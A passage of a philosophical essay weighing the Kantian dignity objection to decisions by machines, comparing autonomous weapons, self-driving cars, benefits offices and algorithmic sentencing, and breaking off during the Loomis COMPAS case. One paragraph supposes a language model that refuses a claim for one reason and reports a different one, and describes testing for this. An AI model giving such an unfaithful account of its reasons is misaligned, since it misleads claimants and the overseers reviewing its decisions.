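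Some critics say that a person killed by a machine could at least have pleaded with a human being. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, replies that a machine built to hold its fire when people throw down their arms might be safer to surrender to, since human captors sometimes torture and kill. That reply is about outcomes, and a critic can still insist that asking someone for mercy is different from triggering a stop condition. I expect most soldiers would see the difference, although a human sniper's target has no chance to ask for mercy either.

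Irreversibility does support a rule that a person should review a case before any harm that later review cannot undo. The rule applies most clearly to killing, where a person would have to approve each strike, so the weapon would no longer be autonomous. It also applies to custody, which would require a hearing at the start, and to benefits, which the office would keep paying until an official had checked the case.

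Compensation does not separate the cases much better. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) thinks that putting wrongs right has value, and that this may count against handing harmful acts to machines if nobody can then answer for them. But she also says it would be fetishistic to prefer more harm merely because someone could be held to account for it. A state can pay a prisoner for lost years, whereas it can pay a dead man's widow but not the man himself. This difference matters only where there was a wrong to put right, and it is the same when a human did the killing.

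### Nobody left to respect

A man sent to prison is still alive, and the guards, lawyers and parole board who deal with him can treat him with respect for years. Killing a man ends all such dealings, so the decision to kill him is the last chance anyone has to respect him. If a machine makes that decision, nobody takes that chance. This version of the argument at least avoids Pop's reply that a missile fired by a human destroys just as much, because it concerns who makes the last decision rather than how much is lost.

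Still, later respect does not make up for its absence earlier. Suppose the prison staff treat the offender decently every day for three years. He may be grateful to them and still complain that nobody decided he should be there. If later respect could compensate for its earlier absence, a well-run prison would make up for a rigged trial. A Kantian especially should reject that, since dignity has no equivalent. So the offender's survival does not weaken his complaint.

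The combatant will never know what killed him, but that may not matter. Haiden suggests that people may keep their dignity after death, which would explain why it is wrong to desecrate a corpse, and he adds that someone can wrong a partner by cheating even if the partner never finds out. If he is right, the combatant's ignorance does not excuse the officer who sent the machine. But then the combatant, despite dying, suffers the same kind of wrong as the offender, who does find out.

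The philosopher Kahn distinguishes basic from non-basic dignity in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022), which makes it harder to argue that killing is a special case. Violations of basic dignity, such as torture, rape and enslavement, badly damage a person's ability to direct his own life within the bounds of morality. Death damages that ability more than anything else, but Kahn classes killing by machine as a violation of non-basic dignity, at least when the targets are combatants, because the killing itself does the damage and any contempt expressed by using a machine adds none. The same reasoning applies to prison, which takes away most of an offender's control over his life whether a person or an algorithm set the term. A Kantian may reply that disrespect need not damage anything, but this reply supports the offender's objection as much as the combatant's.

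A simpler thought behind all this is that the more a decision takes from someone, the more it matters that somebody considers him. That is plausible, but it puts killing at one end of a scale, with parking fines at the other. A life sentence passed on a man of twenty is much nearer to death than to a fine.

### The martial contract

The argument that most plausibly applies only to war comes from Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. Purves and Jenkins had co-written the earlier argument that machines cannot act for the right reasons. Here they concede that machines cannot act for bad reasons either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour the machines. The three philosophers therefore start with a more basic question, which is why one soldier may kill another at all.

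Skerker and colleagues base their answer on claim-rights. A claim-right is a right that others not do something to you, and if you cede it to someone, that person can do the thing without wronging you. In their view, everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, and people fulfil it partly by ceding rights to those who work in them. A soldier cedes his right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who obey the rules of war, and they cede the same right to him, so neither side wrongs the other by shooting. On this account, that is true whichever side has the better cause. Philosophers call this doctrine the moral equality of combatants, and many of them reject it.

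Nobody actually signs this contract, but the philosophers model a volunteer as ceding the right when he enlists. He does not waive it altogether, because then anyone would be permitted to kill him. The philosophers leave aside the harder case of conscripts.

The argument against the weapon then has four steps:

1. A permission to kill is something its holder may choose not to use, so only a being that can have duties can hold one.
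2. Having duties requires an appreciation of the value of human life, which people get from knowing that they will die and from caring about projects of their own.
3. A machine has no such appreciation. It can follow the rules of war, but it cannot tell that they differ in kind from rules for matching shirts and ties.
4. So soldiers cannot cede their right to a machine, and an enemy officer who sends one exceeds his own permission and wrongs the people it targets.

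A rifle does not raise the problem, because the soldier who fires it does the targeting. An army of trained dogs or of children would raise it. Skerker and colleagues say explicitly that the requirement is for agents who can reason morally, not for humans as such. This partly protects them from the charge in the title of Heller (2025), *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

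Soldiers might want to cede the right to a machine that respected surrender more reliably than people do, since the contract is supposed to benefit both armies and this change might benefit them further. The philosophers answer that soldiers cannot cede it, just as one cannot cede a right to a toaster. Their argument therefore depends on the claim about what machines can appreciate.

As it stands, the contract does not apply to courts or benefits offices, because it is mutual and binds people who have taken on the same role on opposite sides. A burglar gains no right to lock up the judge. He is imprisoned for something he did, whereas a soldier is a target because of his role. The contract fits a benefits claimant even less well. She has given up no right, because a correct refusal infringes none, and nobody needs special permission to withhold what is not owed. A firm likewise needs no permission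 to turn down an applicant.

Little stops the argument from extending to courts, however. Skerker and colleagues derive the contract from a general account of institutions, which they first apply to the police. On that account, people cede certain rights to police officers, who may therefore arrest, detain and question a suspect without wronging him if they respect due process. If only beings with duties can receive such rights, a machine cannot have permission to detain anyone, and it would be strange if it could have permission to set a prison term. Skerker and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Someone might object that a burglar *forfeits* his liberty by his crime and never cedes it. But he does not forfeit it to everyone, since his neighbour may not lock him in a cellar for three years. Somebody must hold the permission to imprison him, and we still have to ask whether a machine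 could hold it.

The contract also explains less about machines than it seems to. To show that permissions do not transfer, Skerker and colleagues point out that an accountant who has a client's permission to see her papers may not send them to another firm. But the other firm is staffed by people, and people can lack permission just as machines can, as a terrorist who kills a soldier does. They admit that a missing permission does not explain why being hunted by a robot seems horrible in a way that being killed by a terrorist does not (though one of them does not share the feeling). They explain the difference by the machine's inability to grasp the gravity of what it does, which may well be right but is not specific to war.

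### What only weapons have

Kahn says that people who want to ban autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity have struggled to agree on a property that all and only such weapons have and that is always inconsistent with human dignity. The obvious candidates fail because rifles also end lives and the sentencing model also operates without a human decision.

An objector can combine the two and say that the property is *killing someone without a human decision*. That comes close to fitting all and only autonomous weapons, since it is nearly the definition of the term. A combination can also be wrong when its parts are not, as with drinking and driving. But we know that drunk driving is wrong because drink impairs the skills that driving needs. The objector needs a similar explanation of why the missing human decision becomes a wrong only when the result is death. The appeals to irreversibility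 and the loss of the person were attempts to provide one.

Kahn's requirement that the property belong only to the weapon is also stricter than some objectors need. The case against the weapon is no weaker if sentencing models share the property. The requirement matters only to objectors who want to ban the weapon but keep the sentencing models.

He also denies that any such property would always rule the weapons out. He imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians on the way, while a very accurate autonomous weapon would not. Kahn thinks that dignity itself permits the officer to use the weapon, and can require it if capturing the position would also prevent mass atrocities. His standard for basic respect is that the weapon acts as a responsible combatant would. Kahn does not discuss courts, but by an equivalent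 standard, a model that gave each offender the sentence a responsible judge would give would also show basic respect.

### The self-driving car

If killing is what matters, the self-driving car should trouble us as much as the weapon. The legal scholar Brownsword argues in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo* that the two raise the same question in one respect. He holds that people express their dignity when they freely choose to do the right thing. A habit of leaving moral choices to machines would threaten dignity in this sense.

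He considers a car in a tunnel that must kill either its passenger or a child in the road. Nobody is in control at that moment, but he thinks the decision that matters came earlier, when the community debated what it would allow such cars to do. If the car carries out people's considered judgement, they have not abdicated anything. Where reasonable people disagree, as they do about the tunnel, perhaps each user should have to confirm the default or enter another choice. For a weapon, too, the test is whether people took moral responsibility for the design.

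Brownsword accepts that cars and weapons differ in some ways. War destroys the conditions people need to live and plan at all, so any weapon is hard to justify, autonomous or not. Soldiers also have codes of honour about how one may kill, and at some times and places such a code might condemn autonomous weapons. His comparison concerns the dignity of the people who design and use the machines. He shows that they need not degrade themselves, which answers Saxon better than it answers Sparrow, because the child in the tunnel might reasonably expect more justification than a public consultation.

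A legislature could also take responsibility for the design of a sentencing model by debating it and voting on it. Yet Brownsword sees "obvious threats" to due process and individual rights in the use of machine learning to assess risk in criminal justice. He has in mind there a liberal conception of dignity, which differs from the one he uses to compare the car with the weapon. So his comparison should not be taken to show that using such models in court is acceptable.

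Eggert argues that even self-driving cars and autonomous weapons have to follow different principles, because a car should reduce harm overall, whereas a weapon may attack only people who have made themselves liable to attack. In her view, humans can recognise a moral consideration as one, reason about it in a new situation, and care about getting the answer right, while present machines cannot. She leaves open when a decision needs this ability. But one of her examples is sentencing, where people's interest in having a fellow human decide might be decisive. Sorting recycling is an example of the opposite kind. She distinguishes these cases by the kind of judgement a decision requires, not by whether it is lethal.

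### Judges and doctors

Susienka argues that judges and doctors have special duties. These duties are hard to reconcile with the view that the Kantian objection applies mainly to war, because a judge who delegates a sentence to an algorithm fails a particular person in a way that an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon does not.

The usual excuse for handing decisions to machines, that there is no time to think, is also weaker in court, though backlogs create a different kind of time pressure. Susienka acknowledges that machines sometimes look better than long delays, and someone who has spent a year in custody awaiting a hearing might agree. But a state can fix a backlog by hiring judges.

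Role duties make an existing objection to machine decisions more serious, but they don't supply one. Suppose a judge leaves a sentence to his conscientious clerk, who picks the right one. The defendant can still complain that the person who owed him a decision did not make it. So the complaint is partly about the office and not about machines. Susienka seems to accept this, since she says that even if a machine could bear the moral weight, there would be a further question about whether to pass responsibilities to an agent outside the relationship. But a legislature could give clerks the power to sentence, and the defendant would then lose that complaint. If giving the power to a model would not also remove the complaint, the reason must be something a model cannot do.

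The argument is stronger for a judge than for a doctor, at least when the doctor is choosing a treatment and not refusing one. A doctor's first duty is to get her patient well, so if a program chooses treatments better than she can, insisting on her own judgement would be a strange way to care for him. A judge's duty includes hearing the defendant, and accuracy does less to fulfil that duty.

### Killing and singling out

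The weapon, the car and the sentencing algorithm differ both in whether anyone dies and in whether the machine's decision is about a particular person. The weapon kills a person it has selected. The car may kill someone without having made a decision about that person in particular. The sentencing algorithm makes a decision about a particular person, but nobody dies. A traffic-light system is the remaining case, in which nobody dies and no decision is about a particular person.

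| | The decision singles a person out | The decision singles nobody out |
|---|---|---|
| **Lethal** | Autonomous weapon | Self-driving car, in ordinary driving |
| **Not lethal** | Prison sentence | Traffic-light system |

Badly timed traffic lights cause fatal crashes, and a hiring program might reject a desperate man who then kills himself. Haiden says of the second case that the program's decision was about whether to employ the man, not whether he should live. "Lethal" in the table therefore means that the machine itself may kill. A decision singles someone out if it picks him because of something about him, not just because of where he is standing.

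If the objection is to killing by machine, it should be strong along the top row and weak along the bottom. If it is to machines singling people out, it should be strongest in the left-hand column. The second pattern looks closer to what people find troubling. Hardly anyone thinks a traffic light insults the drivers it stops. People worry about the car mostly because it might crash, and the special worry about letting it decide comes up when it has to choose a victim.

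The four examples differ in other ways too, so we should change one thing at a time. If the car chooses between two pedestrians by estimating their ages, no more people die than before, but the person it hits has a complaint that the victim of a brake failure lacks. Part of that complaint is about the reason for the choice, since age may be a bad one. If the traffic light reads number plates and holds one driver at red for ten minutes as a penalty for unpaid fines, he can ask who decided that, while a driver waiting at an ordinary red light in the next lane has nothing similar to ask. The penalised driver's grievance is trivial, but it resembles that of the sentenced offender.

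We can also imagine a machine that singles out enemy soldiers but doesn't kill them. It catches them in nets and takes them to a prison camp until the war ends. Most people, including the soldiers, would much prefer it to a machine that shoots. But if the trouble with the shooting machine was that nobody decided about this particular man, the machine with nets has the same problem. Anyone who feels that the nets solve the problem was probably objecting to the killing.

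So lethality seems to strengthen the objection where it already applies, and the objection seems to apply only when someone is singled out. Being singled out can't be enough, or the refused applicant would have as good a case as the offender.

### A death sentence and a refused treatment

Suppose a court convicts a man of murder after a fair trial, and a model's output then determines that he is sentenced to death rather than life imprisonment. This case combines killing with nearly everything else that people have objected to. The sentence also condemns what he did, and a judge who owed him a decision did not make it. So although this looks like the worst case of all, it doesn't prove that killing is special.

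If a judge chooses death and a machine carries out the execution, few people will think the machine makes much difference, since the electric chair was already a machine. If a model chooses life imprisonment, most of the complaint about replacing the judge remains. On the argument about appeals alone, an automated death sentence could be *less* objectionable than the automated detention, because appeal judges may hear the condemned man for years before he dies, whereas the man whom a model detained had nobody to hear him for four months. Haiden notes that supporters of the death penalty may insist on due process as well as a conscious decider. Nobody asks for due process before a lawful shot in battle, so that requirement comes from the court setting rather than the killing.

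In the other case, a patient needs a drug to stay alive, and a program correctly refuses to cover it under the rules of her health scheme. She dies of her disease, and nobody has killed her. Anyone who limits the objection to killing must say it does not apply here, whereas Susienka groups such a refusal with a life sentence. Haiden's distinction between deciding on employment and deciding on life does not help much, because although the program decides on payment, everyone involved knows the payment is for a drug that keeps her alive.

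Whether a person can still hear her appeal depends on how ill she is. If she has a year to live, there is time, but if she has three days, she is nearly in the soldier's position. What the program does also matters. If it applies a published limit on cost, she is like the claimant, and the people who set the limit made the decision. If it estimates how much she herself would gain from the drug and compares her with other patients, it has singled her out. It would be odd to tell her family that, because the program only withheld a drug, she had less to complain of than a soldier whom a machine lawfully shot.

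## Whether the objection condemns too much

The Kantian objection holds that a machine may not single people out for grave treatment because nobody then considers them as persons. Some critics charge that this proves too much, because it would also condemn familiar practices in which nobody considers the individuals affected. An artillery crew fires at map coordinates, and a traffic office sends the same fine to every driver its cameras catch, yet hardly anyone thinks that either treats people as less than persons. An objector can reply that these practices differ from the machine's in a relevant way, or that they were wrong all along.

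### Missiles and mines

Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves make the charge about weapons in their reply to Sparrow, arguing that using autonomous weapons shows the enemy no less respect than using accepted weapons does. They add that if an army is permitted to send ordinary soldiers somewhere, but could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons, sending the weapons fits what people ordinarily mean by respect.

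Some of Sparrow's own examples support the other side. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away is unlikely to know whom it will kill. A mine kills whoever sets it off, so its victim is not yet determined when a soldier lays it. If this officer and soldier can respect their victims, then an officer who uses an autonomous weapon does not fail to respect its victims just because he doesn't know who will die. The death may be the same too, since a Hellfire missile does the same damage whether it comes from an autonomous aircraft, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter with a crew.

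Sparrow replies to the last point that an officer who sends an autonomous weapon is using a whole system, including the part that picks the target, and not just a Hellfire missile. That seems right, and it limits the comparison with the cruise missile. The missile officer may not know who is in the building, but somebody in his chain of command chose to hit that building. An autonomous weapon might attack one that nobody had thought about.

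The mine is a closer match, because nobody chooses its victim. But many people are already uneasy about mines, and Sparrow observes that the comparison could make them more uneasy about old weapons rather than less uneasy about new ones. People once widely accepted chemical weapons too. When an accepted practice resembles a suspect one, we can't tell from the resemblance alone which judgement to revise.

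Some objectors hold that a human must decide just before the weapon kills, since that is the last chance to reconsider. MacIntosh, who calls autonomous weapons "fire-and-forget" weapons, discusses this view in an essay on their ethical use. Taken literally, it would rule out every artillery shell, because nobody can reconsider once the shell has left the gun. The objector would do better to demand that a human choose the target, which would allow artillery shells but still rule out autonomous weapons.

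### Officials without discretion

Civil life has counterparts to the artillery shell in decisions made by fixed rules. A camera photographs a driver doing 60 in a 50 zone, and an office sends her the standard fine without asking why she was in a hurry. An examiner fails a student who scores 59 when the pass mark is 60. An official multiplies a family's number of children by a fixed sum, subtracts part of its income and pays the rest. A judge who thinks two years would be the right sentence has to impose five because a statute sets that minimum for the offence. A person takes part in each of these decisions, but a program could replace that person without changing the outcome.

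The official who applies the formula reads the family's file only for the numbers, so the family gets no more consideration from him than from a program. Anyone who objects only to the program seems to think that having a person involved helps, regardless of what that person does.

The mandatory minimum is different, however, because many people object to it for a reason that sounds Kantian, even though no machine is involved. The judge can see that five years doesn't fit the defendant, but the law forbids him to act on that judgment. So the mandatory minimum does not belong on a list of practices that nearly everyone accepts, and an objector who condemns both it and the sentencing model is at least consistent.

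The objection is harder to apply consistently to the pass mark and the benefit formula. Both can have serious consequences, since an examination can decide whether someone becomes a doctor and a formula can decide whether a family can pay its rent. A better defence than calling them trivial is that applying them involves so little judgment of the person. The examiner asserts that the student scored 59, not that she would make a bad doctor, and he ought not to have weighed anything else about her. Sentencing a man involves asserting much more about him.

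### Huq's case against the right

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that no such general right has a sound moral basis. He is writing about machine-learning models that governments use to give people benefits or to coerce them.

Huq first argues that no decision is purely a machine's. Engineers choose the type of model, such as a neural network or a set of decision trees, and, if it is a network, how many layers it has and how they connect. They also select and label the training data, which usually records what other people did, and adjust the model in the light of its results. A right to a decision with some human element would therefore be worthless, because every decision already has one. Huq concludes that the right can only mean that a human must exercise judgement *after* the machine has classified a particular person. He then asks why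 the timing should matter, and suspects that the demand may be little more than an aesthetic preference.

A Kantian can answer that engineers cannot consider a claimant they have never heard of, but this also applies to the legislators who set the speeding fine without having heard of the driver.

Huq also doubts that people treat one another as respectfully as the objection assumes. He thinks "dignity" means little until somebody specifies it, and that it may be a reason to prefer the machine in offices and courts that process cases in bulk. The person deciding your case there can be a powerful stranger who ranks you in a hurry, airs your faults in front of others, and perhaps takes a dislike to you. Users of Woebot, a therapy program, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Benefit claimants often feel stigmatised, and might prefer a computer for the same reason.

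But Kantians can accept that officials can be degrading. An algorithm can be an improvement on such an official without treating people with respect, just as a vending machine is an improvement on a waiter who insults his customers but doesn't treat them with courtesy. Huq does show that a right to a human decision would not be a right to a conscientious human, since the claimant would get whoever was on duty.

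He also does not think the hope of mercy can support a right, since mercy is by definition something nobody is entitled to. This is a problem for Pfaff's appeal to mercy, though the offender could reply that he claims only the chance to ask for it.

He thinks the argument from reasons fails too. States do many things without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. And a machine's decision does have reasons behind it, which its designers supplied when they chose what it should predict and from what data.

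The strongest case against Huq is one he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the case troubling but misleading. If refused applicants could appeal to a human, people wrongly refused like Catherine Taylor would appeal, but so would people correctly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors. Wealth and education would probably be better predictors of who appealed than the merits of the case, and the reviewer would have no easy way to tell the two groups apart. In studies he cites, probation officers who overrode a statistical tool's predictions made them less accurate.

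Huq's largest example is the federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow them. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and one study found that a defendant assigned by chance to a harsh judge could get a sentence six months longer. Huq would rather spend money on auditing and improving machines, and he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

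These arguments concern error and inconsistency, so they don't address the complaint of a claimant who accepts that her refusal was correct. But they do count against giving her the human decision she wants, because doing so may lead to more wrong decisions in other people's cases. A Kantian who holds that dignity has no equivalent must be willing to accept those errors, and many people who are drawn to the objection will not be.

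### People who act for bad reasons

Some soldiers resemble the hostile official. The roboticist Ronald Arkin uses evidence about American troops in Iraq to argue that soldiers often behave badly, and Sparrow finds the argument persuasive. In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Young (2022) makes a similar point against Purves and colleagues, who held that killing calls for the right reasons. Young argues that ordinary soldiers are likely to act for the right reason but may act for a wrong one, whereas a machine can do neither. He thinks the machine is morally preferable. If only reasons count, he would prefer human soldiers only if they were ideal, and even then the lives that machines might save could make machines the better choice.

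This depends on how bad it is to act for a wrong reason. Suppose a soldier acts for the right reason with probability *p*, and otherwise for a wrong one. Let *a* be how much better a right reason is than no reason, and *b* how much worse a wrong one is. In this respect the soldier is better than the machine, which acts for no reason, whenever *pa* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*. If nine soldiers in ten have the right reasons, the machine is better only if a wrong reason is more than nine times as bad as a right one is good. That might be true of racial hatred, but it is harder to believe of boredom or a wish to get home.

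The calculation also applies to a benefits office, except that the office has remedies the battlefield lacks. If an official refuses a claim out of contempt for disabled people, the claimant can appeal and the office can dismiss the official. Some Kantians will still refuse to make the calculation. They may say that if a judge is corrupt, the state owes defendants an honest judge, and that a machine that is neither corrupt nor honest doesn't meet that obligation.

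### Public rules and learned models

The objector still has to explain why the speeding fine is acceptable. The natural explanation is that it follows a public rule, which the driver could have known and obeyed. The legislature can justify the rule to her by pointing out that speeding is dangerous and that a flat fine is cheap to run and treats drivers alike. Even a clerk with no discretion can notice that the camera has caught an ambulance, and tell someone. A learned model may lack all of these features. A person it rejects may have had no way to find out what would count, and the people who run it may be unable to tell her afterwards what did.

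Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Algorithms and Autonomy*, offer a test that suits this reply, drawn from a Kantian idea of respect: whether the people subject to a practice could reasonably endorse it. A driver can reasonably endorse a system of flat fines even when she is fined. One of the book's cases concerns value-added models, which rate teachers by estimating how much each contributed to pupils' test scores. It is harder to see how a teacher could endorse a rating that may lead to her dismissal if she can neither check it nor improve it by teaching better.

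But a head teacher who rates his staff on an unexplained hunch also fails the test. The teacher objects to being judged on grounds that nobody will show her, and she can object to that whoever does the judging. Huq argues that machines are not systematically more opaque than people. Nobody can look inside an official's head, whereas engineers can choose a model that is easier to interpret, or change one input at a time and see what happens. A defendant without legal training may be as baffled by a courtroom as by an algorithm. All of this may be true, but it compares machines with minds, whereas the speeding fine is acceptable because of the rule and has little to do with the clerk's mind.

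Rules and learned models also differ in a way that does concern the decider. A manager who decides to interview nobody without a degree may be unwise, but she has made a decision about people without degrees. If she instead asks a tool to find candidates who resemble the firm's best employees, and the tool drops everyone without a degree, Huq would say that her reasons are built into the machine. Some are, since she has reasons for using it and for choosing those employees as examples. But nobody has a reason for turning down people without degrees, or even knows that the firm is doing it.

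If the manager discovers the pattern, thinks it over and makes it the firm's policy, that complaint disappears, even if the tool goes on doing the sorting. So the problem was that nobody had adopted the pattern, not that a machine had learned it. A benefits agency could likewise publish and defend a formula that a model first produced. Brownsword's idea that a community can take responsibility for a design works well for such a formula, but less well for a network with millions of numerical weights, where the community can do little more than trust the network's record.

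This gives the objector a principled way to accept the fine and reject many learned models, but he can no longer demand that someone consider each person. He can demand only that someone has adopted the ground on which she is treated. By that standard, a legislature could enact a detailed schedule of sentences and let a program apply it without a judge. Susienka would not accept that, since she wants someone to endorse the sentence for the particular defendant.

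### Judging people by statistics

Susienka also objected to judging people by others who resemble them. Huq counters this kind of view by citing the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who holds that even good judgement often relies on generalisations. A parole board that releases a man because he has a job and a family waiting for him is relying on how such men usually behave. Its members learned this from experience, whereas a model would have learned it from data. A program can also consider facts about the man himself if someone supplies them. So the distinction between individual and statistical judgement is not the same as the distinction between people and machines.

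Huq thinks the contrast matters for some decisions, and illustrates why with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because of those odds. A friend walks past, sees blue and believes the same. If the screen was in fact another colour, the owner's mistake needs no special explanation, but the friend's does, perhaps poor eyesight, because her belief was supposed to depend on the actual screen. The owner's kind of evidence may be good enough for predictions, but not for deciding whether a man committed a burglary, because a court that convicted on the odds would convict him whether or not he had done it, and its convictions would deter nobody.

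Huq adds that deterrence is the state's interest, so the convicted man cannot complain of its loss. But the man seems to have a complaint of his own, because the court has blamed him for a burglary on evidence that would have been the same if he had stayed at home.

Huq sees no general problem with predictions. Governments require seat belts and school vaccinations because of evidence about whole populations, and he asks why the same kind of evidence should not support decisions about bail and parole. One reason is that a seat-belt law singles nobody out, whereas a parole refusal based on such evidence keeps one prisoner in prison because of how others behaved, while another is released. The refusal is more like a law that made only certain drivers wear belts because people like them tend to crash. Young drivers already face something similar when they pay more for insurance, though they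 lose money and not liberty. Even before they had computers, parole boards faced the serious question of how much liberty a state may take away on such evidence.

A human board, unlike a table, can still respond to a fact that nobody foresaw. Suppose a burglar has lost the use of his legs since he went to prison. A model fitted to the records of past burglars may not include this fact, but anyone who met him would see that it matters. Huq replies that many laws fix in advance which facts count, so a new fact would make no difference even if an official heard it. This is a good reply to the claimant if her conditions are of that kind. Parole decisions, however, depend on open standards such as dangerousness. Huq expects thousands of these cases to produce sub-rules that cover whatever a person might raise, so that human review will "rarely add anything of value", though the burglar could fairly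 say that his case is an exception.

### Machines that give reasons

The models Huq had in mind make predictions from a set of facts that their designers chose. A language model can read a letter, so the claimant could describe her condition in her own words. The model could also ask her a question and then explain why it was refusing her. Schauer, as Huq quotes him, regards giving someone reasons as a way of showing respect and opening a conversation, and a language model can continue that conversation for as long as she likes.

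The reasons a model gives for refusing a claim may not be the ones that produced the refusal. It might refuse a claimant because of the style of her letter, then write that the reason was her ability to sit at a desk for four hours. Testers can check for this by changing one thing in the letter at a time. If correcting only her spelling turns the refusal into an award, the stated reason did not explain the refusal. Such tests can show that a stated reason is inadequate, but they cannot show that nothing else in the letter mattered.

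Huq points out that people, too, often cannot explain how they reached a decision. The law can still review their decisions, because an appeal court asks whether a judge's written reasons support the sentence and doesn't try to establish what he was thinking. A model's reasons could serve the same public purpose by giving the claimant something definite to dispute. They would not satisfy someone who wants recognition respect, which depends on what actually counted in the deliberation, but neither would the reasons of a judge who made up his mind first and found them afterwards.

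Schauer also thinks that giving a reason commits the person who gives it. An official who refuses this woman because she can sit for four hours ought to refuse the next applicant who can, and should be embarrassed if he doesn't. A model that answers each letter separately makes no such commitment, but the benefits office could make one by checking new decisions against old ones and taking responsibility for the reasons as its own. The office would then have adopted the ground of the refusal, even if no official had read her letter.

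Suppose a model responds to every consideration that should count and reports those considerations accurately. It would be much less like a barometer than the machines Purves and colleagues described. Skerker and colleagues would still deny that it appreciates the value of a life. Their objection is about what a machine has experienced, so better explanations would not remove it.

Language models also weaken the reason for a limit that Huq placed on his own argument. He would not let machines make decisions with an ethical element, and he allows that they may be unfit for decisions whose main purpose is to assign blame. So he defends using machines to predict whether an offender will commit another crime, but not to judge what the offender deserves. He based this limit on what the technology could do, since the models he discussed could make predictions but could not weigh moral considerations.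 A language model will produce an argument about desert and proportion whenever a court asks for one, so anyone who wants to keep it from passing sentence needs a better reason than an inability to address those questions.

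## Sentencing by algorithm

A better reason to keep language models from passing sentence might be that sentencing is the civil decision closest to killing, because the state deliberately does somebody grave harm, and in some countries the harm can be death. Kant wrote about punishment, and his rule gives some offenders a strong complaint about the reason for their sentence, but they could make it against a judge as well as a machine.

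### Kant's rule

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant holds that a court may punish someone only because he has committed a crime, never merely to promote some other good for him or for society. Kant derives this from the ban on treating a person merely as a means. As an example of this wrong, *The Permissibility of Deterrence* describes an offender whom the state uses as a scarecrow, punishing her to frighten other people.

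Kant also thought that the punishment should equal the crime. Ataner reports in *Kant on Capital Punishment and Suicide* that Kant thought a murderer must die, since no life, however wretched, is like death. So Kant, at least, believed that a state could put a man to death and still treat him as a person. He insisted that a court, rather than somebody's private judgement, apply the law of retribution, but he was distinguishing courts from avengers and wasn't comparing people with machines.

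The rule limits leniency too. Kant considers a proposal to spare a condemned man if he lets doctors try dangerous experiments on him. Everyone might benefit, but Kant says a court should reject the proposal with contempt, because justice ceases to be justice once someone can buy it.

Suppose a burglar deserves three years, but the court gives him five because men with his record often burgle again. The court adds the extra two years for the good of society, to prevent future burglaries, and so breaks Kant's rule. It breaks the rule whether the prediction comes from a computer or from a judge's long experience of burglars.

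The court isn't quite using this burglar to deter others, since the extra years need not frighten anybody. He is more like the spectator whom the usher pushed out of the way. But Kant's rule still covers him, because it forbids punishing someone merely for *any* further good. The state might answer that the extra years are a kind of quarantine, not a punishment. Brownsword begins his paper with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose people punish the sick and sympathise with criminals. A court that quarantines the burglar in the same cell, under the same sentence, comes close to punishing the sick. The prediction also need not depend much on his conduct. Brownsword cites a 2016 newspaper report of a test that could supposedly identify future criminals at the age of three.

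*Power, Principle, and Progress* describes a long dispute over whether Kant was a hard-core retributivist or allowed punishment to serve as a deterrent. *Should Criminals Be Punished for Their Folly?* (2026) sets out the common view that Kant's state protects rights by restraint, deterrence and restitution, and argues that this legal order also needs an ethical foundation. Kant says that a court must find a man punishable before anyone thinks of drawing some use from his punishment, which seems to permit some use afterwards.

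Much then depends on whether an offender deserves one exact sentence or any sentence within a range. If a burglar deserves exactly three years, the extra two years of a five-year sentence are wrong. If he deserves anything from two to five years, a court that chooses five because he is dangerous gives him no more than he deserves, and perhaps does not use him merely as a means. On either view, a prediction cannot justify a sentence longer than the most he deserves.

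### Two deciders and two grounds

A judge or a machine can set a sentence, basing it on what the offender deserves or on predicted risk. In the table, "risk" means that the prediction adds time beyond what the offender deserves.

| | Ground: desert | Ground: predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| **A judge decides** | Neither objection | Objection to the ground |
| **A machine decides** | Objection to the decider | Both objections |

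Many complaints about sentencing software apply fully to a judge who, without any software, gives a burglar two extra years because he expects another burglary. The law in much of the United States supports such a judge. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, starts from the premise that judges must weigh both the fitting punishment and the chance of another crime. *Punishing Risk* (2018) describes reformers who want to shift the balance further. They advocate "actuarial" sentencing, which bases sentences on statistical predictions, and promise to turn criminal justice away from past guilt and towards future safety.

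If a machine sentences the burglar on desert alone, he is in the same position as the offender whose three-year sentence was set by a model, correctly and for good reasons. Kant's rule gives him no grounds for complaint. He can object only that no person sentenced him, so his case tests whether the objection to a machine deciding has any force of its own in criminal law.

If a machine adds time for risk, both complaints apply, but they have different remedies. If a judge replaced the machine and still added time for risk, the burglar would still serve two years for crimes he has not committed. Dropping the prediction would remove those two years, but if the machine still set the rest of the sentence, no one would have considered it.

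### The case of Eric Loomis

The best-known ruling on risk scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Loomis with five offences, alleging that he drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still take the other charges into account.

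The judge received a report on Loomis's background that included his scores from COMPAS. This program, made by Northpointe, uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to compare him with a group of similar people. It rates three risks from one to ten: that he will offend before trial, that he will offend again, and that he will offend violently. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone should go to prison.

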